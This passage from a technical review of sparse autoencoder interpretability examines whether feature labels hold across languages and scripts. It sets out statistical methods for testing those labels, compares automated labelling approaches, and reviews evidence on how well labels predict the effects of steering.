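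Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied safety-related features in eight languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, without using feature labels. They gave three chat models translated questions about harmful or ethically doubtful uses of technology, and a panel of language models judged whether each answer was harmful. For every layer and language, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a harmless one.

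The languages shared these features most in the middle layers, but the features predicted the answers best in the late layers. Someone who picks the layer with the strongest safety signal in English may therefore pick one where the signal carries over less well to other languages.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar also tested whether languages use different features to write similar information, a version of the related-feature problem. They matched each of one language's top features to the most similar decoder direction among another language's top features, then averaged the similarities. A high average with few shared features would mean that the two languages do this. In one comparison between English and Hindi, no features were shared and the average similarity was only 0.021, so the Hindi features were not close substitutes for the English ones. English was the most isolated of the eight languages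 on this measure, which is discouraging for labels based mostly on English examples.

These comparisons are sensitive to small changes in ranking. With only five features per language, sharing one gives a Jaccard overlap of $1/9$, or 0.11, and sharing none gives zero. A useful Hindi feature that ranked sixth would not count. The features also predict the model's answer rather than the content of the question, so some of the difference between languages may arise because the models refuse different requests in each, even if they recognise harm equally well.

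*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a similar separation without using SAE features. Direct translations of harmful prompts and culturally adapted versions had similar representations within each language, but both were only weakly connected to the model's English safety representations. The paper describes this evidence as correlational. It also suggests that a test based on translated English sentences, like the FLORES+ one, would miss culture-specific ways of expressing harm.

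## How can a test find where a label stops holding?

A tester can find where a label stops holding by writing texts that contain the labelled concept, changing one thing at a time, and recording when the feature stops activating. Karne's Serbian experiment did something similar for hundreds of features at once. Someone who plans to rely on one feature can choose texts that contain the concept in its label and measure the feature's activation at every token. Most of the effort goes into getting enough good texts, because a small test can easily fail to detect a miss rate of 5%.

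### Deciding what the label implies

Suppose a company wants to use a feature labelled "bribery". The tester should decide beforehand which texts the feature ought to fire on. The label might or might not cover a legal definition of bribery, a politician's denial, or money handed over under threat. If the tester leaves these cases open until the results are in, they can easily excuse any miss as a borderline case.

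The tester also needs a rule for what counts as firing. The loosest rule is any strength above zero. When He and colleagues measured generative accuracy, they counted a text as a success only if the feature reached half of the highest strength stored on Neuronpedia, so some of their failures may be texts on which the feature fired weakly. The stored maximum can also be far too low. One Llama feature had a stored maximum of 2.97 but reached 12.44 on a test sentence listing film titles that contain the word "Hates". It is safer to save the raw strengths, including those below the threshold, and report the miss rate at several cutoffs.

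Before trying new texts, a tester should also check whether the feature fires on shortened copies of its own activating examples, because Tian and colleagues found that many features don't. If the "bribery" feature needs a page of context, its failure to fire on an eight-word sentence is not evidence about languages or wordings, and the whole test should use longer texts.

### Building the texts

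Each starting text needs versions that keep the bribe and change something else, plus controls that have no bribe in them:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting text) | The inspector took $500 to approve the building. |
| Wording | Five hundred dollars persuaded the inspector to sign off on the building. |
| Register | lol the inspector pocketed 500 bucks and suddenly the building's fine |
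| Context | The starting text at the end of a long email about drainage |
| Language | A Serbian translation |
| Script | The same Serbian sentence in the other alphabet |
| Concept removed, similar words | The inspector paid $500 for a course on how to approve a building. |
| Everything | The museum opened a second entrance for schools. |

As well as translations, a test should include texts that native speakers write from scratch, using whatever people actually say in their language. In British English, for example, a "brown envelope" can mean a bribe, but a literal translation may mean nothing to a reader elsewhere.

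A language model can produce most of the remaining texts. Tian and colleagues got more varied texts by asking for ten at once than by asking ten separate times. Karne gave the paraphrasing model detailed rules, such as not changing "outbreak" to "epidemic" or "may" to "will". The similarity filter then rejected the first attempt at 97 of the 300 English paraphrases.

Even so, native speakers found errors of meaning in 74 of the 300 Serbian paraphrases, all of which had passed the filter. A paraphrase can stay similar overall to the original sentence even if it flips a negation or swaps the subject and object, and Karne asked the checkers to look for both errors. Having two checkers per language helps, since the two Serbian checkers both saw 100 of the sentences and agreed on whether to correct them in only 77 cases.

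The checkers should also mark whether each text contains the labelled concept before anyone runs the model. Karne judged this afterwards and only for a sample of misses, so the true failure rate is hard to work out. With every text marked in advance, the tester can calculate the miss rate directly from the texts that contain bribery.

Checking every token catches features that fire mid-sentence and then stop, but it allows more accidental hits in languages that the tokeniser splits into more tokens. Karne's English originals averaged 26 tokens and the Cyrillic Serbian ones 45. A feature that fired at random on 0.5% of tokens would fire at least once in 12% of English texts of that length and 20% of the Serbian ones. Some of these chance firings would count as hits and make the feature look better in Serbian than it is. A test can measure how often this happens by running the feature on unrelated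 texts of the same length, language and script.

### How many texts are enough?

Suppose the "bribery" feature fires on all 60 English texts. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the texts are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is $(1-p)^{60}$. The largest miss rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049.$$

A feature that detects a concept in all 60 test texts could still have a true miss rate of about 5%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of texts. By the same rule, a tester who wants to claim that a feature fires on fewer than 0.1% of unrelated texts needs about 3,000 of them with no false alarms. This is practical because the tester can use existing text in each language, though someone should check that none of it contains the concept.

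When there are some misses, the usual 95% interval extends $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ on either side of the measured rate. For a miss rate of about 35% in 50 trials, this is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{50}} \approx 0.13,$$

or 13 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 48%. Getting the interval down to 5 points either way would take about 350 texts.

Testing the feature on the same sentences in two scripts allows a more precise comparison. Suppose it misses 15 of 60 sentences in Latin script and 21 of the same 60 in Cyrillic. Only the sentences where its result differs between scripts help show whether script matters. Suppose it fires only in Latin on eight sentences and only in Cyrillic on two. If script made no difference, each of these ten would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur 11% of the time. The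 gap might be real, but 60 sentences are too few to show it.

A tester who tries twenty features and keeps the best one needs to calculate the final figure on new texts, because chance probably raised that feature's score a little on the first set.

#### When many sentences share one feature

Testing a claim about labels in general requires many features, and the usual formula can then give a confidence interval that is much too narrow. Suppose a tester runs ten features on ten Serbian sentences each. Three features miss every sentence and the other seven miss none. The miss rate is 30%, and the formula for 100 trials gives an interval of 9 points either way. But each feature gave the same result on all ten of its sentences, so there were effectively only ten trials, and the interval should be about 28 points either way. The next ten features could easily include just one that fails, or as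 many as five.

The remedy is to resample whole features. At layer 53, Karne's 1,392 pairs of a feature and a sentence came from only 555 features. Each round of resampling draws 555 features at random, allowing repeats, includes all the pairs for each one drawn and recalculates the miss rate. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from 10,000 rounds. For Cyrillic Serbian, it extends about 4 points either way, compared with 2.5 if the pairs were treated as independent. The difference is larger at layer 16, where the interval for Latin Serbian extends about 6 points either way instead of 2.4.

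Sentences can repeat as well. When Karne compared Cyrillic miss rates for accepted and corrected paraphrases, resampling sentences gave an interval nearly twice as wide as resampling features did. In a test of a single feature, the starting sentence is the unit to resample. If the test uses six versions of each of 60 sentences, the sample size is 60, and counting 360 trials would make the result look much firmer than it is.

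### Is the label wrong, is the feature narrow, or does another feature take over?

A miss on a text that fits the label can have at least three explanations, and each calls for a different fix.

The label may be wrong or incomplete. For example, a feature in the model Qwen3-4B was labelled as firing on English negative contractions ending in "n't", but *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it did not fire on "won't" or "don't" in tests, but did fire on "can't". To detect this kind of error, the tester can write texts that imitate the feature's examples without using the label, as Tian and colleagues did. If the feature fires on these imitations but not on texts written from the label, the label is wrong or incomplete. The tester should then rewrite it and test it on new texts, because a label rewritten to explain the old results will fit them.

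The feature may also be narrow, firing on English imitations but not on Serbian texts in which native speakers have confirmed the same concept. A feature may also be narrow in script alone. Karne's "musical instruments" feature could be an example, since it fired on the Serbian sentence about a violin-type bow when it was written in Latin letters but not in Cyrillic. Adding "in English" would make almost any label for a narrow feature more accurate, but the feature would be no more useful for monitoring Serbian.

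These two explanations are easy to confuse outside English, because the tester imitates mostly English examples. It also helps to run the feature on ordinary Serbian text and read the passages that make it fire. If the "bribery" feature fires on Serbian reports of all kinds of court cases, its label probably needs to mention courts. If it hardly fires on Serbian text at all, the feature is narrow.

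Finally, a different feature may fire on the texts that the labeled feature misses. The Serbian bribery texts might instead activate a feature for corruption in general, or a more specific one for kickbacks. An SAE computes every feature's strength in the same pass, so the tester only has to look up which features fired on the missed texts. Some of these may be chance matches. If there are ten missed texts and each of 16,384 features fires on a random 5% of texts, about 17 features would fire on at least four of the ten. The tester should therefore look for a replacement using half of the missed texts, then check that it also fires on the other half and doesn't fire on unrelated texts.

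If the replacement holds up, the user can monitor both features, but will get false alarms from both. Karne left this question to future work, so it is unknown how often another feature takes over in the Serbian misses. If the user finds no replacement, the model may still represent the bribe in a way that the SAE doesn't separate out. A probe trained on Serbian examples could help check this.

### Can better labelling methods find the limits?

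Several groups have built tests into the labelling process. Their methods produce better labels, though the evidence is mostly in English. A better label can at most show the user that a feature is narrow, because it can't make the feature fire on more inputs.

SAGE labels a feature by proposing explanations and testing them in a loop. GPT-5 reads ten top-activating examples and proposes four explanations, at least one of which must describe what should *not* activate the feature. It writes a sentence to test each explanation and receives the feature's actual activation strength on that sentence. It can then accept, reject or refine the explanation, or try a different sentence, and it continues until it has settled every explanation or run out of turns. A final step combines the accepted explanations into one label. For a feature labelled as thread synchronisation in code, SAGE tested the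 sentence "He turned the lock on the door." The feature stayed at its baseline, and the new label excludes ordinary locks.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method at four layers in each of three models. Averaged over the twelve layers, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59. Predictive accuracy, the correlation between predicted and actual strengths on unseen text, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. GPT-5 wrote the labels for both methods, so a stronger labeling model doesn't explain the gain. But the comparison covered only ten features per layer. Generative accuracy is also very close to what SAGE's loop is designed to improve, so the smaller gain in predictive accuracy is probably the fairer measure.

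He and colleagues took a different approach with SAEExplainer, training a model to write labels that pass the test. The labelling model is a chat version of the model under study, and it never sees any example texts. Training works as follows:

1. The researchers add the feature's decoder direction to the labelling model's activations at a placeholder token, and train it to reproduce Neuronpedia's default labels.
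2. For each of several thousand new features, the model writes six candidate labels. Another model writes four texts from each label, and the label's score is the highest activation on any of the four.
3. Further training makes the best-scoring label more likely and a plausible but weaker one less likely. The researchers then repeat the second and third steps with the improved model.

At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, this raised generative accuracy on 300 unseen features from 33.9% to 58.4%. Resampling the features gives an interval of 20 to 29 points for the gain. But labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in the ordinary way reached 55.7% on the same layer, so a stronger labelling model alone gave most of the improvement. Across the six layers in the study, SAEExplainer's labels scored about 3 to 9 points higher than Claude's.

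The scoring rule could also hide the failures that matter for response range. It counts only the strongest activation, so a label can win even if three of its four texts fail. He and colleagues saw a related problem when they raised the number of candidate labels from two to ten. Generative accuracy went up, but the labels got worse at identifying what the model wrote when the feature was amplified. They concluded that rewarding maximum activation makes labels lose some of the feature's broader meaning.

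PRISM gives a feature several descriptions instead of one. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sorted them into five groups by meaning and had Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each group. For a neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, the descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and words like "a" and "an". A list like this might explain some of Karne's odd cases, such as the "emergency preparedness" feature that fired on negotiations with prisoners.

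The measured benefit depends on how the descriptions are scored. Here, the score is the chance that a text written from the description activates the neuron more than a control text does, so chance level for a single description is 0.5. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85. When Kopf and colleagues swapped in descriptions of other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, since one of five wrong descriptions may fit by luck. Averaged over all five, the real descriptions scored 0.65 and the swapped ones 0.52, so many of the real descriptions were probably weak.

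None of these results show whether the labels hold in languages other than English. Kopf and colleagues used the English part of a web collection by default. Han and colleagues and He and colleagues reported scores for whole layers, without a breakdown by language. Other languages came up in SAGE by accident, for example in a feature that fires on a pair of Chinese characters. SAGE would be the easiest method to extend to other languages, because its instructions could require one hypothesis about another language or script for every feature.

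Andrylie and colleagues labeled features using examples from 15 languages. The features fired on about 85% of the texts that a scoring model judged to fit their labels. But each feature they chose belongs to a single language, so the result doesn't show whether using examples from several languages would produce a "bribery" label that works in all of them. Karne proposes drawing top-activating examples from several languages, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts, but hasn't tested either idea. The examples would probably have to be selected separately for each language, because the strongest ones overall may still be mostly English.

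### Saving the label with its results

A miss rate is measured for one wording of a label. If a directory changes a feature's label from "bribery" to "corruption trials", a different set of texts fits the label and the old miss rate no longer applies, even though the feature hasn't changed. Neuronpedia's labels have no version numbers, so users couldn't tell from the site that the wording had changed. The tester should therefore save a copy of the label.

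The tester should save the raw activations too. If the label changes later, someone can then recalculate the miss rate without running the model again, as long as the old texts cover the new concept. A record for the hypothetical "bribery" feature might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Number 10482, layer 31, with the exact versions of the model and SAE |
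| Label | "bribery" |
| Origin of the label | Name of the labelling model and prompt; retrieved 1 October 2026, copy saved |
| Date of the test | 5 October 2026 |
| Rule for firing | Strength above zero at any token |
| Texts | 60 starting sentences; two native speakers per language checked every version |
| Misses, English reworded | 4 of 60 (7%; interval 3–16%) |
| Misses, English chat style | 11 of 60 (18%; interval 11–30%) |
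| Misses, Serbian in Latin script | 15 of 60 (25%; interval 16–37%) |
| Misses, Serbian in Cyrillic | 21 of 60 (35%; interval 24–48%) |
| False alarms on unrelated texts | English 1 of 300; Serbian 5 of 300 in each script |
| Likely cause of the Cyrillic misses | A "corruption" feature fired on 13 of the 21; unconfirmed on new texts |
| Not tested | All other languages, long conversations, coded language |

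The last row may be the most useful because it shows a user with Hindi data that the record contains no evidence about Hindi, which the label alone would not show. The intervals come from a formula that works better than the simple one when misses are rare.

### What would it cost to test a whole dictionary?

A test like this is too expensive to run on every feature. Andrylie and colleagues spent about $50 on 540 features, $5 to write the labels and $45 to score them. At that rate, a dictionary of a million features would cost about $93,000, and the 50 million entries on Neuronpedia about $4.6 million. These estimates cover only automated work, not native speakers. SAGE is also expensive at this scale. It uses roughly 26,500 GPT-5 tokens per turn, so a single turn for each of 16,384 features would take over 430 million tokens. For the smaller models, SAEExplainer needs around ten hours on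 one high-end graphics processor to train a labeller for a layer, after which new labels take little compute.

Running the model takes few resources by comparison, because one pass over a text gives the strengths of all the features in a layer. But a single set of translated sentences isn't enough to flag every feature that responds inconsistently, because most features rarely fire. In Karne's data, only 923 of the 16,384 features at layer 53 fired at the end of both an English sentence and its reworded Russian version, and only 437 did at layer 16. Checking every token would catch more features, but 300 English sentences contain only about 7,900 tokens. A feature as rare as the Olympic one in GPT-2 would be expected to fire on about one of those tokens.

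A more realistic plan is to screen the common features this way and run full label tests only on the few that someone intends to rely on. Karne paid each checker $125 to $200 for 200 pairs of sentences. At those rates, having two native speakers check 60 texts for each of ten features would cost about $750 to $1,200 per language and condition.

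## Does a label predict what steering will do?

A label written from the texts that activate a feature is a poor predictor of what steering with that feature will do. Some features push a model towards the concept in their label, but many others barely affect the output or have an effect that the label doesn't mention. A quick test of how a feature changes the model's next word helps identify the features that work for steering. Prompting the model still beats SAE steering by a wide margin on the best-known benchmark. Nearly all of this evidence comes from English prompts to open models with at most nine billion parameters.

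### What steering adds to an activation

In its simplest form, steering adds a fixed multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream at one layer. If $h^{(t)}$ is the activation at token $t$ and $d_f$ is the feature's decoder direction, then

$$h^{(t)}_{\text{steered}} = h^{(t)} + c\,\hat{d}_f, \qquad \hat{d}_f = \frac{d_f}{\lVert d_f \rVert}.$$

The direction $\hat{d}_f$ has length 1, so the coefficient $c$ alone sets the size of the change. A positive coefficient amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) applies this formula at every token of the prompt and the reply.

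A steering coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the typical length of the activations. At the steered layers, this length was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A coefficient of 10 is therefore a large change in the Llama model but a negligible one in the Qwen model.

Setting a feature to zero changes nothing where the feature is inactive, but steering with a negative coefficient subtracts the same amount of the feature's direction everywhere. Negative steering might therefore suppress a concept in a Serbian sentence where the feature fails to activate, but it can also push activations outside the range the model normally produces.

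The formula uses only the decoder direction, whereas a label written from top-activating examples describes what the encoder weights respond to. If $u_v$ is the vector that the model uses to score output token $v$, steering changes that token's score by roughly $c\,(\hat{d}_f \cdot u_v)$. This estimate ignores the later layers, which may transform the added direction or cancel it out. It is usually more accurate near the end of the model, where few layers remain.

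Anthropic made steering famous in 2024 by amplifying a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that made the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) examined features related to social bias. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, it found that the model's abilities declined when the steering coefficient was outside a "sweet spot". Steering also had unintended effects, and the contexts in which a feature fired did not always match its effect on behaviour. Huang, Geiger and colleagues had already found that neurons with high-scoring labels had little causal effect.

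### Labels written from a feature's effects

Labels meant to predict a feature's effects could be written from those effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual labels, mostly taken from Neuronpedia, with labels from two other methods. One method gives the labelling model the tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes or suppresses most. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random snippets of text and gives the labelling model the tokens whose scores change most.

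One feature in the study fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but promotes words about war. The two topics are connected in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who knew only what the feature fires on might amplify it to make a model discuss business, and get talk of war instead.

To test the labels, the researchers let a model continue three open-ended prompts while they amplified a feature, and then did the same with two random features. A judge model read the label and chose which of the three sets of text matched it. The labels based on outputs did better on this test, while the usual labels did better at predicting which texts activate the feature. The gaps were often large, reaching 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

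Even with the best labels for residual-stream features, the judge picked the right set only about 66% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This is a modest result, because the judge only had to distinguish the feature from two random ones, and a label that was vaguely on topic could be enough for that.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the usual label with one based on promoted tokens for 100 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. The two labels were similar for 41% of features. For 23% they described complementary aspects of the feature, and for another 23% the label based on promoted tokens named a broader concept. The labels had no clear relation for the remaining 13%. The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common in an ordinary directory of labels.

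For steering, these results favour Neuronpedia's newer labelling prompt, which includes promoted tokens, although a list of tokens can describe only effects that show up in particular words. A high label score doesn't guarantee that the label predicts what steering will do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that Paulo and colleagues found that several scores based on a feature's inputs correlated negatively with one based on interventions.

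### Choosing features by what they change

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed a cheap way to find features that are worth steering with. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The feature's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They then take the listed token that the model ranks highest and calculate

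$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p,$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. A token with a substantial probability also has a rank near the top, so the score is nearly the same as the increase in that token's probability.

A feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. It fires on the word "primary", which is also the token it promotes most, so a label based on its inputs would agree with one based on its promoted tokens. Yet moderate steering has no visible effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if completing "primary school". A layer-22 feature that promotes "hair" has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. With a suitable coefficient, it makes the model write a fluent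 sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess. This feature may fire on words that tend to come just before "hair", in which case a label based on those words could miss its effect.

Arad and colleagues scored 2,600 features from Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 from Gemma 2 9B, and found that few scored high on both measures. They then counted how many of the 20 listed tokens appeared in each steered continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Part of this difference is built in, because the output score is based on the same tokens. About 60% of features had an output score below 0.01, so most had almost no effect on the tokens they supposedly promote.

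Features with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the model. In the first half, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the middle both scores were low. This is a problem for steering in several languages, because models share features across languages most in the middle layers, and Karne's content features missed Serbian sentences most often at the deepest layer tested.

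Liu and Deng reached a related conclusion from model weights alone. They looked for features whose most strongly promoted tokens form a tight cluster, such as "freezer", "frozen" and "ice". About a quarter of features in the two Gemma 2 models qualified, averaged over layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last one. These shares depend on the cutoffs, which they set by checking features by hand and taking the median of one late layer for each measure.

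They then removed some of these features from texts where they fired strongly. The score of a feature's top token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for similar features without a tidy cluster. A fall of 0.8 more than halves a token's odds relative to a token whose score stays the same. So the promoted tokens do predict an effect for this group of features.

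Some features have effects that a topic label can't describe. Liu and Deng identified features that influence attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. Removing one of them typically changed the predicted attention pattern at least nine times as much as removing a matched feature. A label such as "legal contracts" could correctly describe where such a feature fires, even if the feature mainly changes which earlier tokens the model uses.

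The two studies seem to disagree about the early layers of Gemma 2. Many features there have a clear cluster of promoted tokens, but amplifying early features rarely makes the model produce those tokens. Gemma uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so a direction that represents the input word "primary" will appear to promote "primary", whatever the later layers do with it. For an early feature in a model like this, the list of promoted tokens may be another description of its inputs.

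### Does SAE steering beat simpler methods?

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, gave SAEs a poor result. It rates each steered reply on whether it includes the intended concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one bad rating pulls it down sharply. Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 1,000 pairs of a concept and a feature, and then kept only features with a high enough output score:

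| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (learned change to activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (learned steering direction) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

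Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from better feature selection, but their table supports a smaller one. Selection by itself improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the increase from 0.140 to 0.470 appeared in the rerun, before any selection. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge model could explain the rerun's higher score.

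The selected average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the cutoff, while the other methods' averages include all of them. The higher average therefore doesn't help a user who wants to steer towards one of the missing concepts. Even so, the result at layer 20 is evidence in favour of SAEs, because it shows that a feature's measured effect on the output contains useful information that the original choice of features did not.

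*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) reports that SAEs come close to LoRA on *AxBench* when a supervised procedure both selects and labels the features. This weakens the claim that SAE directions are bad for steering. But the supervised procedure loses some of the appeal of a public directory, where a user can search for a label without collecting examples of the concept. In the original results, LoRA achieved little more than half of prompting's score.

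Better feature selection may improve steering further. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour doesn't give the best steering. Features whose directions resemble that of a probe for the behaviour tended to work about as well as the top-ranked ones. A likely reason is that SAEs split concepts across features, so the feature with the best label carries only part of what a user wants to change. Good selection makes SAE steering competitive with some trained methods, but these studies give no reason to prefer it to a prompt when a prompt works.

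### What happens when the coefficient changes?

The usual way to confirm a label is to steer with the feature at one strength and read the results. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that this checks one cell of a larger grid. The columns are coefficients, from strong suppression to strong amplification. The rows are a single feature, several features together, and a random direction that disturbs the activation by a similar amount.

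Their main example is a feature in the chat model Qwen3-1.7B labelled "AI self-disclaimer". Its top examples are replies that deny having personal thoughts or emotions. They asked the model eight questions such as "Are you sentient?" and collected 12 replies to each at every coefficient, for 96 replies per column:

| Coefficient | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
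| Replies flagged as broken by a standard check | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Suppressing the feature reduced disclaimers, as the label predicts. Amplifying it made them disappear, although the label predicts that they would stay near their already high baseline or rise slightly. At +500, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher, describing itself in one reply as "deep in contemplation and introspection". At +1,000, it repeated this vocabulary in loops.

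The replies at +500 were less coherent than their results on the standard check would imply. That check flags very short replies and immediate repetition of words or characters, so it misses replies that keep reusing the same phrases. By a stricter measure, only 12 of the 96 replies were intact, compared with 89 without steering. The loss of disclaimers is clear, but most replies had both the new voice and damaged text.

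A feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B gives a cleaner result. Its label is also "AI self-disclaimer", with an added reference to comparisons with humans. Steering with a coefficient of −200 reduced the share of replies with a disclaimer from 97% to 61% and raised the share written in a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. About 89% of the replies were intact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the new voice as replacing the disclaimer, which is too strong, because 61% of the replies contained both. The label predicted the fall in disclaimers but not the switch to "we".

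Other features had effects closer to what their labels predicted. In Qwen, amplifying a feature labelled "humans creating art" steadily increased the philosophical vocabulary in the replies, except for a slight drop at the highest coefficient. A feature labelled "metaphysical questions" appeared to reverse its effect at +1,000, but 89% of those replies were word loops or nonsense. In Llama-3.1-8B, amplifying a feature for encyclopedic talk about AI put that vocabulary into 50% to 80% of replies about recipes and cars, and 83% of the replies stayed intact.

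It is unclear how often a feature switches from one coherent effect to another. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features, using 12,000 replies, flagged one candidate, which the researchers rejected after reading its output. The screen was not a good test because Qwen's text was already repetitive at coefficients high enough to change its style, and the screening rule failed to flag even the original disclaimer feature.

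The labels also came from the study's own collection of replies. A label written from a large text corpus might have mentioned contemplation as well as disclaimers. The study is still a good reason to try several coefficients, but it doesn't show what share of published labels would fail.

### Can several features together do something their labels don't predict?

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed three Qwen features together, those labelled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Going by the labels, this shouldn't affect a recipe for tomato soup. But some recipes kept their layout and had meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" where a quantity or ingredient should be.

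An obvious explanation is that any large enough push would damage the text. The size of the joint push depends on the angles between the three directions. Their pairwise cosines are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so the length of their sum is

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91.$$

Suppressing all three at −500 therefore changes the activations by about 955. For comparison, the researchers also steered with 50 random directions at −1,000, a change of almost the same size. Placeholder codes appeared in 7 of 72 replies with the three features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. Suppressing the philosophy feature alone at −1,000 produced them in 1 of 90 replies. Five other sets of three features produced none in 360 replies, although they often damaged the text in other ways.

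This is fairly strong evidence that the directions matter as well as the size of the push. The exact rate is much less certain, because the 72 replies came from only six prompts and four of the seven failures were soup recipes. The test also counts only one distinctive kind of damage, so it doesn't show that these three features are more harmful overall than any others.

The result held only partly in the other models. In Gemma, amplifying three features together damaged 58% of replies on practical tasks, compared with 2% for random directions of the same size. In Llama, suppressing three features broke 21% of such replies and random directions broke none. Suppressing one feature with an equally large push broke 12.5%, and the difference from 21% could be chance. Across all three models, strongly suppressing or amplifying feature directions did more damage than doing the same with random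 ones. The evidence that combining features does more damage than an equally large push on one feature is weaker.

Someone who plans to suppress a "deception" feature has good reason to test the model on unrelated tasks too, because a fall in deceptive answers is of little use if the model has also become worse at writing instructions.

### Steering the language of the output

Most research on steering in several languages is about controlling which language the model writes in. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, looked for features that fire much more strongly in one language than in five others, in a similar way to Deng and colleagues. They then prompted Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B to translate English sentences, left the target language out of the prompt, and steered a single feature to select it.

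Steered models wrote in the intended language 92% of the time on average, so what activates these features predicts their effects. A feature that fires on Spanish and little else can make a model write Spanish. But naming the language in the prompt produced the intended language slightly more often and gave much higher scores for translation quality. The steered models usually translated the sentence correctly and then kept going, often with meaningless text.

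Steering was more useful when the task was harder. Llama-3.1-8B read a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language:

| Share of answers in the target language | Instruction only | Steering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 36% | 38% | 84% |
| Spanish | 29% | 80% | 95% |
| Chinese | 20% | 82% | 96% |

The combination also gave the most correct answers, mainly because more answers were in the right language. These results probably overstate its advantage over prompting alone in a typical chatbot. Zwirner and colleagues used models without chat training, which are less likely to follow an instruction, and they reported the best of several features, chosen after seeing the results.

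Training the SAE on more languages seems a natural way to improve this. *Multilingual Steering by Design* tested the idea with two sets of SAEs that differ only in their training text, which was English Wikipedia for one and Wikipedia in 21 languages for the other. Instead of one feature, *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) uses the difference between the average feature strengths in the target language, $\bar{z}^+$, and in all the others, $\bar{z}^-$:

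$$z' = z + \alpha\,(\bar{z}^+ - \bar{z}^-).$$

The prompt asks for a translation into one language while the steering pushes towards another. These are the results at the layer that gave the best translations for each model:

| Model and layer | SAE | Output in the steered language | Translation quality (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | Multilingual | 54.4% | 73.6 |
| | English only | 52.2% | 73.2 |
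| | Gemma Scope | 45.0% | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | Multilingual | 57.0% | 73.3 |
| | English only | 60.9% | 71.6 |
| | Llama Scope | 0.1% | 2.7 |

The paper describes the multilingual SAEs as consistently better, but their gains over the matched English-only SAEs are small in Gemma and mixed in Llama. Both sets did much better than the public SAEs, so something other than the training languages must account for most of that gap.

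English training data is a particularly weak explanation for Llama Scope's near-total failure, because Zwirner and colleagues used single features from the same public suite and got the right language 74% to 99% of the time. One possible cause is that *Multilingual Steering by Design* used the same strength, $\alpha = 5$, for every Llama SAE, even though feature strengths can be on different scales in different SAEs.

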